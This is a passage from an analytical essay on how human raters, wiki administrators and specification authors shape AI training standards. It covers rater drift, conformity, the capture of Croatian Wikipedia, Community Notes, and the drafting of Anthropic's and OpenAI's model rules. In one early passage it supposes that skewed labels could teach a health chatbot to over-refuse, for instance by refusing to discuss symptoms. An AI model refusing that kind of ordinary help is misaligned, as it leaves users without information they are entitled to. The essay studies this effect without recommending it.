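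People who check an AI model for harmful answers may be in the same position, because their work helps make such answers rarer. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments judged AI outputs. Suppose that 1,000 answers from a health chatbot include 200 dangerous ones and 100 borderline ones. A rater flags 230 answers, made up of all the dangerous ones and 30 of the borderline ones. The next version gives only 20 dangerous answers and the same 100 borderline ones. The rater would flag 50 answers by the old standard. If the rater instead flags 60 of the borderline answers because dangerous ones are rarer, the total is 80, and the developer will underestimate how much the model has improved.

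Training would also suffer, because three quarters of those 80 flags are for borderline answers and the chatbot would mostly learn to avoid giving them, perhaps by refusing to discuss symptoms. The shift in the rater's standard only partly explains that share, since borderline answers would make up 60 per cent of the flags even if the standard had stayed fixed.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People searching for rare targets, such as tumours in screening scans or weapons in luggage, tend to become less willing to report one and so miss more. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that people who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, while those who get no feedback tend to widen the category.

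Many AI raters probably resemble the second group. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course by survey and online research specialists (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), describes common practice as giving raters written instructions but no feedback, then checking quality after the data are collected. Expert raters may behave differently. *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, novices reading images reported more of them but experts reported fewer. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. If it is real, a panel of physicians might miss the few dangerous answers that remain, while crowdworkers on the same project might flag harmless ones.

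The effect may be modest outside the laboratory. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people counted more symptoms as mental illness when severe symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small. A moving threshold for harm should also matter less for preference labels, because a rater can pick the better of two answers without deciding where harm begins.

### Raters and examiners over months and years

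Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed a labelling project for about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They trained together on 65 tweets, then worked separately through seven batches of about 500.

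On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two students gave the same label about 94 per cent of the time at first and about 68 per cent by the end. Agreement across the whole project was 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual convention, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline.

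Harder tweets don't seem to explain it, because agreement was nearly the same for long and short tweets. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests inattention. Timing was the best predictor of agreement, which was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches were more spread out and coincided with tests and the end of term.

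Abdulmumin and colleagues treat the near-perfect agreement as a benefit of labelling at the same time. However, although the software hid each student's labels from the others, students who reached the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and talking. If so, the early figures overstate how much they agreed independently, and agreement later fell partly because they could no longer confer.

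These measurements also can't detect drift when all the raters in a pool shift in the same direction. If all three students had gradually become more likely to label a tweet negative, their agreement could have stayed at 0.92.

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) studied the people who marked the writing paper of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency were not stable, so their marking in one session was a poor guide to the next. An examiner's severity can also change within one sitting. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of practical exams for medical students, examiners scored filmed performances among the live ones. The same film scored 6.2 per cent lower when examiners saw it late in the sequence rather than early. Live students'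 scores showed no significant trend, so the effect would be easy to miss without the films.

Yet scores from a large marking operation can be steady. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that markers became slightly more severe on short English answers and shifted in both directions on essays. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding is plausible. With enough markers, independent shifts cancel out, but a shift that every marker shares, perhaps from fatigue late in the day, would not.

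### A standard that outlasts the people who set it

If one rater's standard drifts, the problem can end when that rater leaves, but a group's standard may last longer. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied how such standards form, using a stationary point of light, which seems to move when seen in complete darkness. In the procedure described in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, a participant watched the light for two seconds, said how many inches it had moved, and repeated this 100 times. Since the light never moved, participants had nothing to check their estimates against.

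People who estimated the light's apparent movement alone settled on standards of their own. When they gave their estimates aloud in a group, the estimates converged on a shared figure. Participants whom Sherif later tested alone still used the group's figure, according to *Autokinetic Effect*, an encyclopedia entry on the illusion. They had apparently come to see the light that way, rather than just agreeing out of politeness.

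The experimenter could also shift people's judgments without a group. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif recounts that when someone was giving estimates of around three inches, telling them they were underestimating tended to raise the figure to five or six. A project manager can send a similar message to an AI rater who has never met a colleague.

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the same illusion to test whether an arbitrary standard could persist after everyone who introduced it had left. Baum, Richerson and colleagues summarise the experiment in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*. Each group began with a majority of confederates, who announced greatly exaggerated estimates, and the real participants went along with them. The researchers then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants,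 and afterwards kept replacing the earliest participants with newcomers. Each replacement counted as a generation. The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate had left, but it shrank steadily until people were giving normal estimates.

Simple arithmetic shows how a standard can both persist and fade. In a hypothetical group of four that begins with three confederates and one participant, each newcomer gives an estimate four fifths of the way from what they would have said alone to the average of the other three, and then sticks to it. Once nobody in the group has ever sat with a confederate, about half of the confederates' exaggeration remains. If newcomers move only halfway towards the others, about 14 per cent remains. The standard decays because every newcomer brings some independent judgment, and it decays faster when they bring more.

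Baum and colleagues ran their own version with a task in which some choices really were better than others. Groups of four students at the University of California, Davis, repeatedly chose between solving a word puzzle on a red card and one on a blue card. A red puzzle paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a compulsory break of one, two or three minutes, depending on the group. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

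A puzzle took about a minute, so red paid roughly 10 cents a minute, and blue paid 12.5, 8.3 or 6.3 cents a minute with a break of one, two or three minutes. With the three-minute break, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute break, most groups still favoured red, but two swung sharply towards blue. With the one-minute break, blue paid better, but groups leaned only weakly towards it and kept changing.

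The groups found the better option and passed it on when the evidence was clear, but different groups ended up with different habits when it was weak. Raters get clear evidence about some questions, such as whether a drug dose is correct. On others, such as whether to urge a healthy man to have a PSA test, they won't find out on the job if their habit is wrong. Both experiments suggest that an inherited habit would be hardest to change on questions where raters get no such feedback.

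In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters who had worked together agreed 62 per cent of the time about whether a text contained stigma. When a newcomer joined two of them for the next round, agreement fell to 39 per cent. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7 per cent of the texts, and the two veterans in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The veterans may have developed a shared standard that the newcomer hadn't learned, or the newcomer may have been unusual, and one newcomer is too few to tell which. There is no evidence in these figures that the newcomer was wrong, but a project manager would be tempted to retrain that person in either case.

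### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often hold calibration sessions, in which raters compare judgments and discuss difficult cases. These sessions can clear up a misunderstood instruction, but agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the judgments have improved. Sherif's participants, who were estimating how far a stationary light had moved, agreed more closely after hearing one another's estimates.

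Discussion can make a panel less accurate. Suppose eleven raters each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about an answer. If they judge independently, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, although any two raters agree only 58 per cent of the time. If they talk first and always defer to the most senior rater, they agree completely but are right only 70 per cent of the time.

Such sessions may not produce much agreement to begin with. *“On the same page”?* studied general practitioners who received feedback on how severely they had marked medical students. It found no evidence that the feedback reduced the differences between examiners. The doctors judged their own severity poorly, and became worse at it after the feedback. The paper notes that earlier efforts to train examiners had also had disappointing results.

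The doctors may have differed from Sherif's participants because his participants heard other people's answers while forming their own, about something they had no experience of. The doctors learned about their marking afterwards and had their own ideas of what a good consultation looks like. If that is the reason, a developer should worry more about a chat channel where raters discuss live cases than about an occasional report on a rater's severity.

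Markiewicz and colleagues held a session to answer raters' questions after the first 30 dialogues, but deliberately used none of the texts as examples, so the session did not spread particular verdicts. Agreement hardly rose, and the raters' differences remained visible in the data. This approach suits a pool meant to represent a range of opinion better than it suits a team applying one company's rules.

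### Seeing an AI's answer first

Developers can save time by showing raters an AI model's suggested label and asking whether it is correct. In their course, Eckman and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on this by Jacob Beck and others, including two of the course's three instructors. Participants had to read a company's carbon emissions from a table. In one example, the table shows 533, the screen gives the figure as 523 "according to the AI", and the participant must confirm or correct it. The course presents the result as evidence that such suggestions can introduce automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong.

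If people can accept a wrong number with the right one on the same screen, they may be at least as suggestible when judging which of two answers is more helpful, with no table to check. The experiment didn't test that. Even if they are, the harm from suggestions wouldn't necessarily outweigh the benefit. A suggestion that is right 95 per cent of the time could improve the work of a tired rater who is right 85 per cent of the time.

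Raters who accept the same wrong suggestion from an AI model all make the same mistake, so hiring more of them wouldn't correct it. If a developer trains the next model on their labels and uses it to supply the next round of suggestions, the mistake can persist however often the raters are replaced. This would be like keeping one of Jacobs and Campbell's confederates in the group permanently. Raters may also consult an AI without being asked to, as the contractors dismissed from ChatGPT projects reportedly did.

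### How far this applies to paid AI raters

Paid raters often work alone from written guidelines and may never meet. The experiments on groups don't apply directly to such raters, because a newcomer can't copy an estimate they never hear. In the arithmetic above, if newcomers gave no weight to the others, the exaggeration would end as soon as the last confederate left. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students shared their training but then worked at different times, and they grew further apart rather than settling on a common standard.

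Some groups of raters resemble the laboratory groups much more closely. Anthropic's select workers and OpenAI's early contractors, for example, discussed difficult cases in shared chat channels. A dozen physicians who write rubrics for one specialty might do the same. Such a group could keep passing on a habit after its founders have left, especially if new members join one at a time.

Raters who work alone can learn what earlier people thought from reference answers, worked examples and qualifying tests instead of conversation, and these documents don't fade as memories do. An entry test can preserve a lean better than imitation alone. In the earlier calculation about urologists, 0.74 of an original lean of 0.8 survived a complete change of raters, compared with about half of the exaggeration here. A wrong answer in a qualifying test could therefore last much longer than the exaggerated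 estimate in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment.

Pay probably strengthens conformity, because contractors have work to lose and Sherif's participants did not. But written guidelines give raters a fixed standard, which Sherif's participants lacked when they judged an imaginary movement. A rule that an answer must tell a man with blood in his urine to see a doctor leaves little room for drift or imitation, unlike a rule that an answer should be "balanced".

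None of the studies described here followed one group of RLHF raters for months. The Setswana project comes closest, but its three students judged the mood of tweets rather than comparing a chatbot's answers. A developer could study its own raters cheaply by slipping old items into their work. If twelve raters each judged 50 old answers again and were as inconsistent as the crowdworkers in *Consistency is Key*, about 156 of the 600 verdicts would change. Without drift, about 78 would change in each direction, give or take 12. If the pool had become 5 percentage points more likely to flag an answer as harmful, about 93 would change to harmful and 63 to harmless, which is just enough to detect. Giving the same answers to new recruits who haven't seen the old labels or taken the old test would help show whether medical opinion in general had also changed, perhaps because of a new trial.

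## Long-run observation of online moderation

Most of the groups in those experiments lasted a few hours. Some online communities have governed themselves for more than twenty years, and their software records who changed what, who could overrule others and when they gained that power. Their members are mostly volunteers who edit encyclopedias or check social media posts.

### Administrators on growing wikis

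A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Most wikis have administrators, who can also delete pages, lock them against editing and block other users. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested whether wikis follow Michels's "iron law" that a few people end up ruling even democratic organisations. They used the full editing histories, up to April 2010, of wikis on many subjects hosted by the company Wikia. Most of the 76,473 wikis were tiny, so they took the 1 per cent with the most contributors. After they discarded corrupted records, 683 wikis remained, with a median of 218 contributors and seven administrators.

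Shaw and Hill recorded three measures of oligarchy for every week of each wiki's life: whether the wiki appointed a new administrator, how many edits administrators made to the pages where the community discusses its rules, and how often administrators undid the edits of experienced contributors. To keep vandals out of the last measure, they counted someone as experienced only after five edits that nobody had undone, and only if others had undone at most a quarter of that person's edits.

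All three measures moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. A wiki with twice as many registered contributors as an otherwise similar one had about 14 per cent lower odds of appointing an administrator in a given week. Its administrators also made about 2 per cent more edits to the rule pages and undid about 3 per cent more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill misread their own coefficients when they give these last two effects as 3 and 5 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth, which is far too large. They also describe both effects as fractions of an edit per week.

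The result about appointments is stronger, but "registered contributors" includes everyone who ever made an edit, even people who left years ago. Because the comparison holds current activity fixed, a wiki with more registered contributors is also one with more former contributors. By the paper's coefficients, if a wiki doubled its pages, registered contributors, weekly editors and weekly edits while keeping the same administrators, its odds of appointing another would rise by about 10 per cent. Busy, growing wikis therefore kept appointing administrators, but too few to keep pace with their growth.

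Undoing an experienced contributor's edit is also weak evidence of self-interest, because the contributor can be wrong. On Seattle Wiki, which the paper uses as an example, nobody became an administrator between late 2005 and 2010, although the number of contributors kept rising. Yet the administrators undid experienced contributors' edits less often over time. The study is good evidence that formal power on wikis tends to stay with a few people, but much weaker evidence that they use it against everyone else.

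### Evidence against an iron law

Wikipedia is far larger than any wiki in that sample, and historical research on it has had more mixed results. In *Wikipedia*, Rijshouwer, Uitermark and de Koster (2023) used archives and 118 conversations and interviews to study the site and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind it. They found that power concentrated for the reasons Michels gave but also dispersed again, and that the outcome depended on struggles between the people involved.

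Wikipedia's bureaucracy grew partly out of those struggles. Editors who wanted equal treatment, or wanted to stop others from dominating them, pressed for formal procedures. *Organizing Democracy* (Rijshouwer, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, calls bureaucracy an effective means of contesting concentrated power. This is nearly the reverse of Michels's argument that an organisation's machinery helps its leaders stay in place.

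An earlier study, Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), followed a single Wikipedia policy, which requires that readers be able to verify what articles say. It found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. But Konieczny later concluded that a few of the most active members of Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between editors, seemed to dominate most decisions.

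These findings can all be true. Shaw and Hill estimated an average tendency across hundreds of wikis and noted that some were more democratic than others. A historical study can show how people resisted that tendency in one unusually large and closely watched community, but it can't show how often resistance succeeds elsewhere. People can reverse the tendency by writing procedures and insisting on them, so "iron law" is too strong a name for it.

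### Rules that outlast their authors

A wiki's rules can stay in force after the administrators who wrote them leave. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) mapped the links between 1,976 pages that state, explain or comment on English Wikipedia's rules. Volunteers had created more than half of the official policies and guidelines by May 2005, when the site had less than a fifth as many active editors as at its 2007 peak.

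Heaberlin and DeDeo measured a page's importance by the probability that a reader following links at random would arrive at it. Eleven of the 20 most important pages in 2015 dated from before 2004, when the site had less than 3 per cent of its peak number of editors. Pages' importance in 2001 correlated at 0.87 with their importance in 2015, so newer pages seldom displaced the early ones.

Many early pages never became important, though, and a page's age predicted little once Heaberlin and DeDeo accounted for how many people had edited it. Their map includes only pages that still existed in August 2015, so it would miss any early rule deleted before then. It is also based on links rather than wording, so the page on neutrality could keep its place at the top even if later editors rewrote most of it.

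Early rules may also last because they are good, or because people who like them are the ones who join. We don't need a theory of oligarchy to explain why an encyclopedia still asks its editors to be neutral. Heaberlin and DeDeo describe a less benign possibility, in which the first editors are mostly students with flexible hours and might write rules that favour people who can answer criticism quickly. Someone with a full-time job who joined ten years later would then lose arguments under those rules, even though nobody had designed them to exclude that person.

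On Wikipedia, a banner at the top of a page shows whether it is a policy, a guideline or only a proposal. In *Templates and sovereignty*, Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026) traced how 15 rules in five language editions got their banners. For ten of the rules, 32 people made all 35 of the edits that set or challenged the rule's status. English Wikipedia alone had 46.5 million registered users by late 2023, up from about 600,000 at the end of 2005. The policies are presented as reflecting the community's consensus, but Jankowski and colleagues argue that these 32 people determined that consensus.

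Some of the other five rules were contested. Three drew 33, 51 and 87 participants, and 69 people voted on the Spanish edition's rule on deleting articles. On the English page about reliable sources, editors repeatedly replaced one another's banners until Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, changed the banner himself. The dispute ended soon afterwards.

Anyone could have challenged the uncontested banners, so the lack of challenges may mean that people agreed with them, or that hardly anyone was looking. Jankowski and colleagues chose their 15 rules deliberately, so "ten out of fifteen" is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. But about half of the rules had a settled status within a year of their first edit, which fits Heaberlin and DeDeo's finding that people who are present early have unusual influence.

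### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

None of this is capture. The clearest case of capture is Croatian Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reconstructs the case from interviews, press reports and the Wikimedia Foundation's own assessment.

Croatian Wikipedia opened in 2003. Between 2005 and 2007 its founders became much less active, and a second generation of administrators took over. One of them, whom the paper calls Admin 1, was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat", Wikipedia's term for a user who can appoint administrators. People now rose in the ranks through personal relationships with a core group.

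A second figure, Admin 2, built what one interviewee called a personality cult. Its members coordinated privately on Discord and Telegram, then presented their decisions on the site as settled. According to the same interviewee, Admin 2 installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see technical data that exposes one person running several accounts. The checkusers' access mattered because the group used fake accounts to rig elections. One checkuser eventually fabricated data to clear Admin 2 during an investigation.

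From at least 2011, the group used its control to change what readers saw. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave known denialists' low death tolls the same weight as historians' estimates.

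Editors who objected had their changes undone and their accounts blocked. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another editor's work on LGBT subjects was repeatedly deleted over small faults of language or style. The edition had no written policy on when administrators could block people, and many editors gave up and left.

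Correction took about a decade because the group controlled most of the local remedies. The page on administrators included no procedure for removing one. Elections were little use because the group had fake accounts, controlled the people who could expose them, and became harder to outvote each time a critic left.

Outside help was slow partly because each language edition writes its own rules and chooses its own leaders, and the Wikimedia Foundation's staff rarely intervene in local affairs. Discussions across editions also tend to be in English, which probably kept some Croatian editors from making their case.

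Volunteers nevertheless documented the abuses in public discussions, and in 2018 the news outlet Balkan Insight reported on the Jasenovac article. By 2020 many of the administrators had lost their positions, largely through the efforts of volunteer editors, and the worst offenders had lost all access to Wikipedia. The Foundation published its assessment in 2021 and called the episode "project capture". Kharazian and colleagues explain the takeover in much more detail than its end.

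The new administrators had added basic rules about their own conduct by July 2022, but a policy on blocking was still a proposal that October. One new administrator reported spending so much time dealing with vandalism that little was left for developing rules.

### Why Serbian Wikipedia escaped

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are closely related languages, each with its own Wikipedia. A fourth edition, Serbo-Croatian, serves speakers of all three. Nationalist bias appeared to some degree in all four editions, but only the Croatian one was completely taken over.

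| Edition | Active editors per month | Readers' devices per month | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | No |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | Yes |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | No |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | No |

The figures are averages since 2016. Kharazian and colleagues propose that three conditions together made capture likely on Croatian Wikipedia: the edition was a valuable target, it was closed to new leaders early on, and it ran on personal authority instead of formal rules.

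The comparison supports the condition about value fairly well. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had so few editors to defend them that they should have been captured first if capture depended only on ease. But they also had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition, which was for all speakers, offered little to someone promoting one nation's version of history. Interviewees described it as a place for outcasts and refugees from the other three editions.

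Serbian Wikipedia was as attractive a target as the Croatian edition but much more open. One of its founders recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint other administrators. Another interviewee estimated that about half its editors were liberals and half were right-wingers, so neither side could easily take over.

Serbian Wikipedia also had written procedures for appointing and removing administrators. Voters needed an account at least three months old and a record of recent edits, which made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts. A formal local organisation, Wikimedia Serbia, brought outside attention and new kinds of volunteers.

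It is hard to say which of these differences protected the Serbian edition. Only two of the four editions were valuable targets, and those two differed in openness, formal rules, number of editors and how long their founders stayed. The paper predicts a moderate risk for a valuable project that is open but informal, or closed but formal. None of the four editions fits either description, so the study can't test that prediction.

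Openness on its own looks risky, because if anyone can become an administrator after a month, a determined faction can send twenty people to do so. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge this danger and argue that Serbian Wikipedia avoided it by combining openness with rules. It may also have been lucky that its early volunteers were politically mixed.

The lack of formal rules on Croatian Wikipedia could partly result from the capture, since people in power have little reason to write a procedure for their own removal. Rules also help only if somebody independent applies them. The Croatian group, for example, used a hate-speech policy to silence a critic.

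The explanation also rests on only 15 interviews, five with people who mainly edited the Croatian edition and four with people who mainly edited the Serbian one. The interviews took place in 2022, after the outcome was known, and a founder is not a neutral source on the founder's own open policy. None of the researchers is fluent in the languages concerned, but they checked their themes against machine translations of the editions' discussion pages and found that they matched. Two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles did not respond to interview requests.

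The capture is well established, because the articles and editing histories are public and the Foundation reached the same conclusion. The account of how it worked is credible. The three conditions are best treated as a hypothesis drawn from one captured edition, though editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia made similar complaints about abusive blocks, fake accounts and decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups. Kharazian and colleagues also cite research on Reddit, where a few moderators controlled clusters of related forums.

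### Community Notes and its busiest raters

Community Notes, on the social network X, is closer to AI rating work because its members score short texts. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

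At the core of the system is a formula that predicts each rating:

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The software estimates all of these from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the formula attributes the pattern to slant. Only approval that slant can't explain counts as helpfulness.

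Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1, and they score a helpful note as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The larger camp all rate note A helpful, and the smaller camp all rate it unhelpful. Note B is rated helpful by 80 per cent of each camp. A simple vote would favour A, by 90 per cent to 80. If the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous, the formula gives A a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0, and gives B no slant and a helpfulness of 0.3. B scores higher on helpfulness, so a faction can't get its notes displayed just by being numerous.

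Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed the complete public record of Community Notes from January 2021 to December 2025. About 1.3 million people gave 184 million ratings, and roughly 20 per cent of them gave 80 per cent of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything, rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.79 in 2025.

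Nearly all of that rise happened in the first year. The coefficient was 0.78 in 2022, 0.81 in 2023 and 0.79 in both later years. It jumped and then levelled off, although Nudo and colleagues conclude that activity has become increasingly concentrated in a shrinking core.

A fifth of 1.3 million people is still a large group, and the effective number of raters on that split could be as high as about 400,000, far more than in any AI rating pool described earlier. But the average note has only about 84 ratings, so a handful of people who rate thousands of notes can affect many of them.

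Nudo and colleagues tested the influence of the most active raters by removing them from the data and rerunning X's published algorithm. Without the ten most active, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes (3 per cent) no longer qualified for display. Another 7,768 notes lost the status of "not helpful", which normally hides a note unless a user chooses to open it. The researchers then removed the 10,000 most active, about 0.8 per cent of raters (the paper gives a figure a hundred times too small). Of all the notes rated "not helpful" in either the original run or the new one, only 69 per cent had that status in both.

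Removing the ten busiest raters in the simulation affected thousands of notes, but the simulation didn't test whether losing the same number of ratings at random would have changed as many results. Some notes must be so close to the threshold that losing any ratings could change their outcome. The simulation also didn't account for other volunteers rating the notes instead. And the notes that disappeared may have been good ones, in which case the ten raters were useful rather than dangerous.

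The busiest raters also appeared to be the most partisan. Nudo and colleagues scored people by whether their ratings tended to defend or criticise posts from Democratic and Republican accounts. The most active tenth split into two camps more sharply than less active raters did, and leaned Republican overall. However, this score can't distinguish bias from accuracy. If one party's accounts posted more false claims, a careful rater would seem to oppose that party.

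A system that requires agreement between camps gives each camp something close to a veto. Nudo and colleagues cite a simulation study which found that a small minority of bad actors can suppress reliable notes.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI raters

Chatbots are at least as valuable a target for capture as Croatian Wikipedia, since far more people read their answers. Ordinary raters have too little job security to build a position like Admin 1's, but their supervisors may have enough. A senior urologist who wrote the entry test, decided which raters got more work and settled disputed answers in a private chat would control entry and precedent much as the Croatian group did, with no written procedure for appeals.

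A captured pool of raters would probably be easier to remove than the Croatian Wikipedia administrators, who kept their positions for years partly because nobody with authority over them was willing to use it. A developer can dismiss a supervisor, or an entire agency, in a day. That protects the developer against a faction among its raters, but it doesn't protect the public if the developer itself is steering the results, because AI companies have no equivalent of the volunteers from other Wikipedia editions who pressed for change.

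Early rules might persist for somewhat different reasons. A developer doesn't need a community's consent to rewrite a rubric, but scores from the new version would not be comparable with the old ones. A team that wants to show steady progress therefore has a reason to keep its first rubric, along with any omissions by the first dozen physicians.

Community Notes differs from most labelling work because its raters choose what to rate. People with strong views can seek out posts that annoy them, and Nudo and colleagues found that raters returned to the same authors far more often than chance would explain. A developer can prevent this by assigning answers to raters at random, but that doesn't prevent it in red-teaming, where people often choose their own line of attack.

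Developers could copy the idea of rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree, but they would have to record who gave each label. Like the reward models built to detect hidden context, the method would fail if an entry test had already excluded the people on one side of the disagreement.

The largest difference is that outsiders can inspect Wikipedia. Anyone who reads Croatian could see what the article on Jasenovac said, compare it with other editions and look up who had changed it. Journalists and volunteers built their case this way, and it still took about a decade. An AI developer's labels, rubrics and arguments over difficult cases usually stay inside the company. A similar group of raters could therefore do much more damage before anyone noticed, though it could also do less if its employer removed it early.

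## Case reports on who writes the rules, and trials of public input

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their model specifications, which makes these easier to inspect than labels and rubrics. Outsiders know much less about the arguments behind the wording, and they often learn what companies tell their raters only through leaks.

### The people behind two specifications

Anthropic is unusually precise about who wrote Claude's constitution. Askell and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that Amanda Askell wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty, good values and concentrations of power, and was the main person responsible for revising the autumn 2025 draft. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature. The acknowledgements name 43 Anthropic employees in all, most of whom gave feedback, and 16 outside commenters.

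The outsiders include a Catholic bishop, a Catholic priest, legal scholars and several researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. The acknowledgements don't explain how Anthropic chose them or which of their suggestions it accepted.

Several Claude models also commented on drafts and often wrote first-draft text for the human authors. A model's outlook comes partly from the rules its developer used to train it, so a model that helps with drafting could carry the assumptions of the old rules into the new ones. Askell and colleagues want to know when Claude disagrees with the document, but it is least likely to disagree on points that earlier training has settled.

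It is less clear who approves the constitution. Askell and colleagues give the final say on safety to Anthropic's "official processes for legitimate decision-making", but do not say who takes part in them. They also tell Claude not to support any individual or group inside the company that tries to bypass those processes. If the training works, this guards against capture by a faction. It does not help if someone steers the official process itself, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

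OpenAI's process involves more people, but the company publishes no comparable list of who wrote which part. It says revisions usually follow public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, or new products. It tries to keep the text up to about three months ahead of how its models behave.

OpenAI also keeps the better public record of changes. It issues dated versions and describes some revisions in its *Model Release Notes*. The note for 18 August 2026 mentions new wording on how models should relate to teenagers and the removal of outdated guidance for older models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October, which reorganised the guidance around five values. Anthropic commits in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) to keeping an up-to-date version on its website, but a current version alone doesn't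 show what the previous one said.

Independent readers check these revisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked through a line-by-line comparison of the October version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. Such a comparison would reveal a rule that had been added quietly, but not who had asked for it or who had objected.

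### Should a few people write the rules?

A small group can notice when two rules conflict. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, argues that without a constitution, a large company may leave different parts of a model's behaviour to different teams. One team might train a chatbot to respect a 58-year-old man's right to decide about a PSA test, while another trains it to send him to a doctor whenever there is legal risk. Writing all the rules in one document forces somebody to look at both.

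OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. It argues that nobody can hold the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head, so the result improves when many people from different departments contribute. The two positions can be reconciled, since a few editors can keep a text consistent while many people search it for mistakes. It is harder to tell who wins when an editor and a reviewer disagree about values, and neither company publishes such disputes.

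Named authors are also easier to hold to account. Askell answered questions about the constitution in a public interview (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). In October the conservative Washington Free Beacon examined the ethicists behind it (Sibarium, 2026, *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*). A critic would find it harder to examine the views of dozens of unnamed contributors. However, a drafter's philosophy is not evidence of capture, because a drafter with an unpopular view may still be doing the job the company described.

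The third advantage is speed. A handful of people can repair a harmful rule in an afternoon, but they can introduce one just as quickly, and mandatory review slows down both.

Askell and colleagues say they aim for value judgments that a wide range of people could be comfortable with, though they concede that the result isn't fully neutral between ethical positions. A small group is therefore less of a problem than it would be if two lead authors simply wrote down their own tastes. In that case, by the sampling arithmetic from earlier, the effective number of people behind the rules would be at most about two. Still, people who try to be fair can correct only for disagreements they know about. If all the drafters assumed that more medical information is always better, none of them would think to ask a patient who had regretted a test.

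The drafters' power is also hard to judge from the text alone. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that much of the document is deliberately hedged, so a great deal depends on the training process that turns it into behaviour, and that Anthropic has disclosed too little about this process. If that is right, the staff who build the training examples are also writing rules, with less public scrutiny than Askell gets. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has specialised models that don't fully fit it.

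Mowshowitz suggests a modest check in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic could promise to ask Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change to the rules, and to announce publicly if it overrides either. This would make it harder for management to change the rules quietly. It would also mildly entrench one drafter, and a model trained on that drafter's text, by giving them a permanent place in the process. The promise still seems worth making because neither would have a veto, though it could also cover a rotating outside reader.

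### Instructions come from the client

Specifications also reach the raters. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described the first version as intended guidelines for researchers and for the AI trainers who work on RLHF. This supports what researchers who study data work often argue, that raters are the wrong place to look for capture because the client decides which labels are correct.

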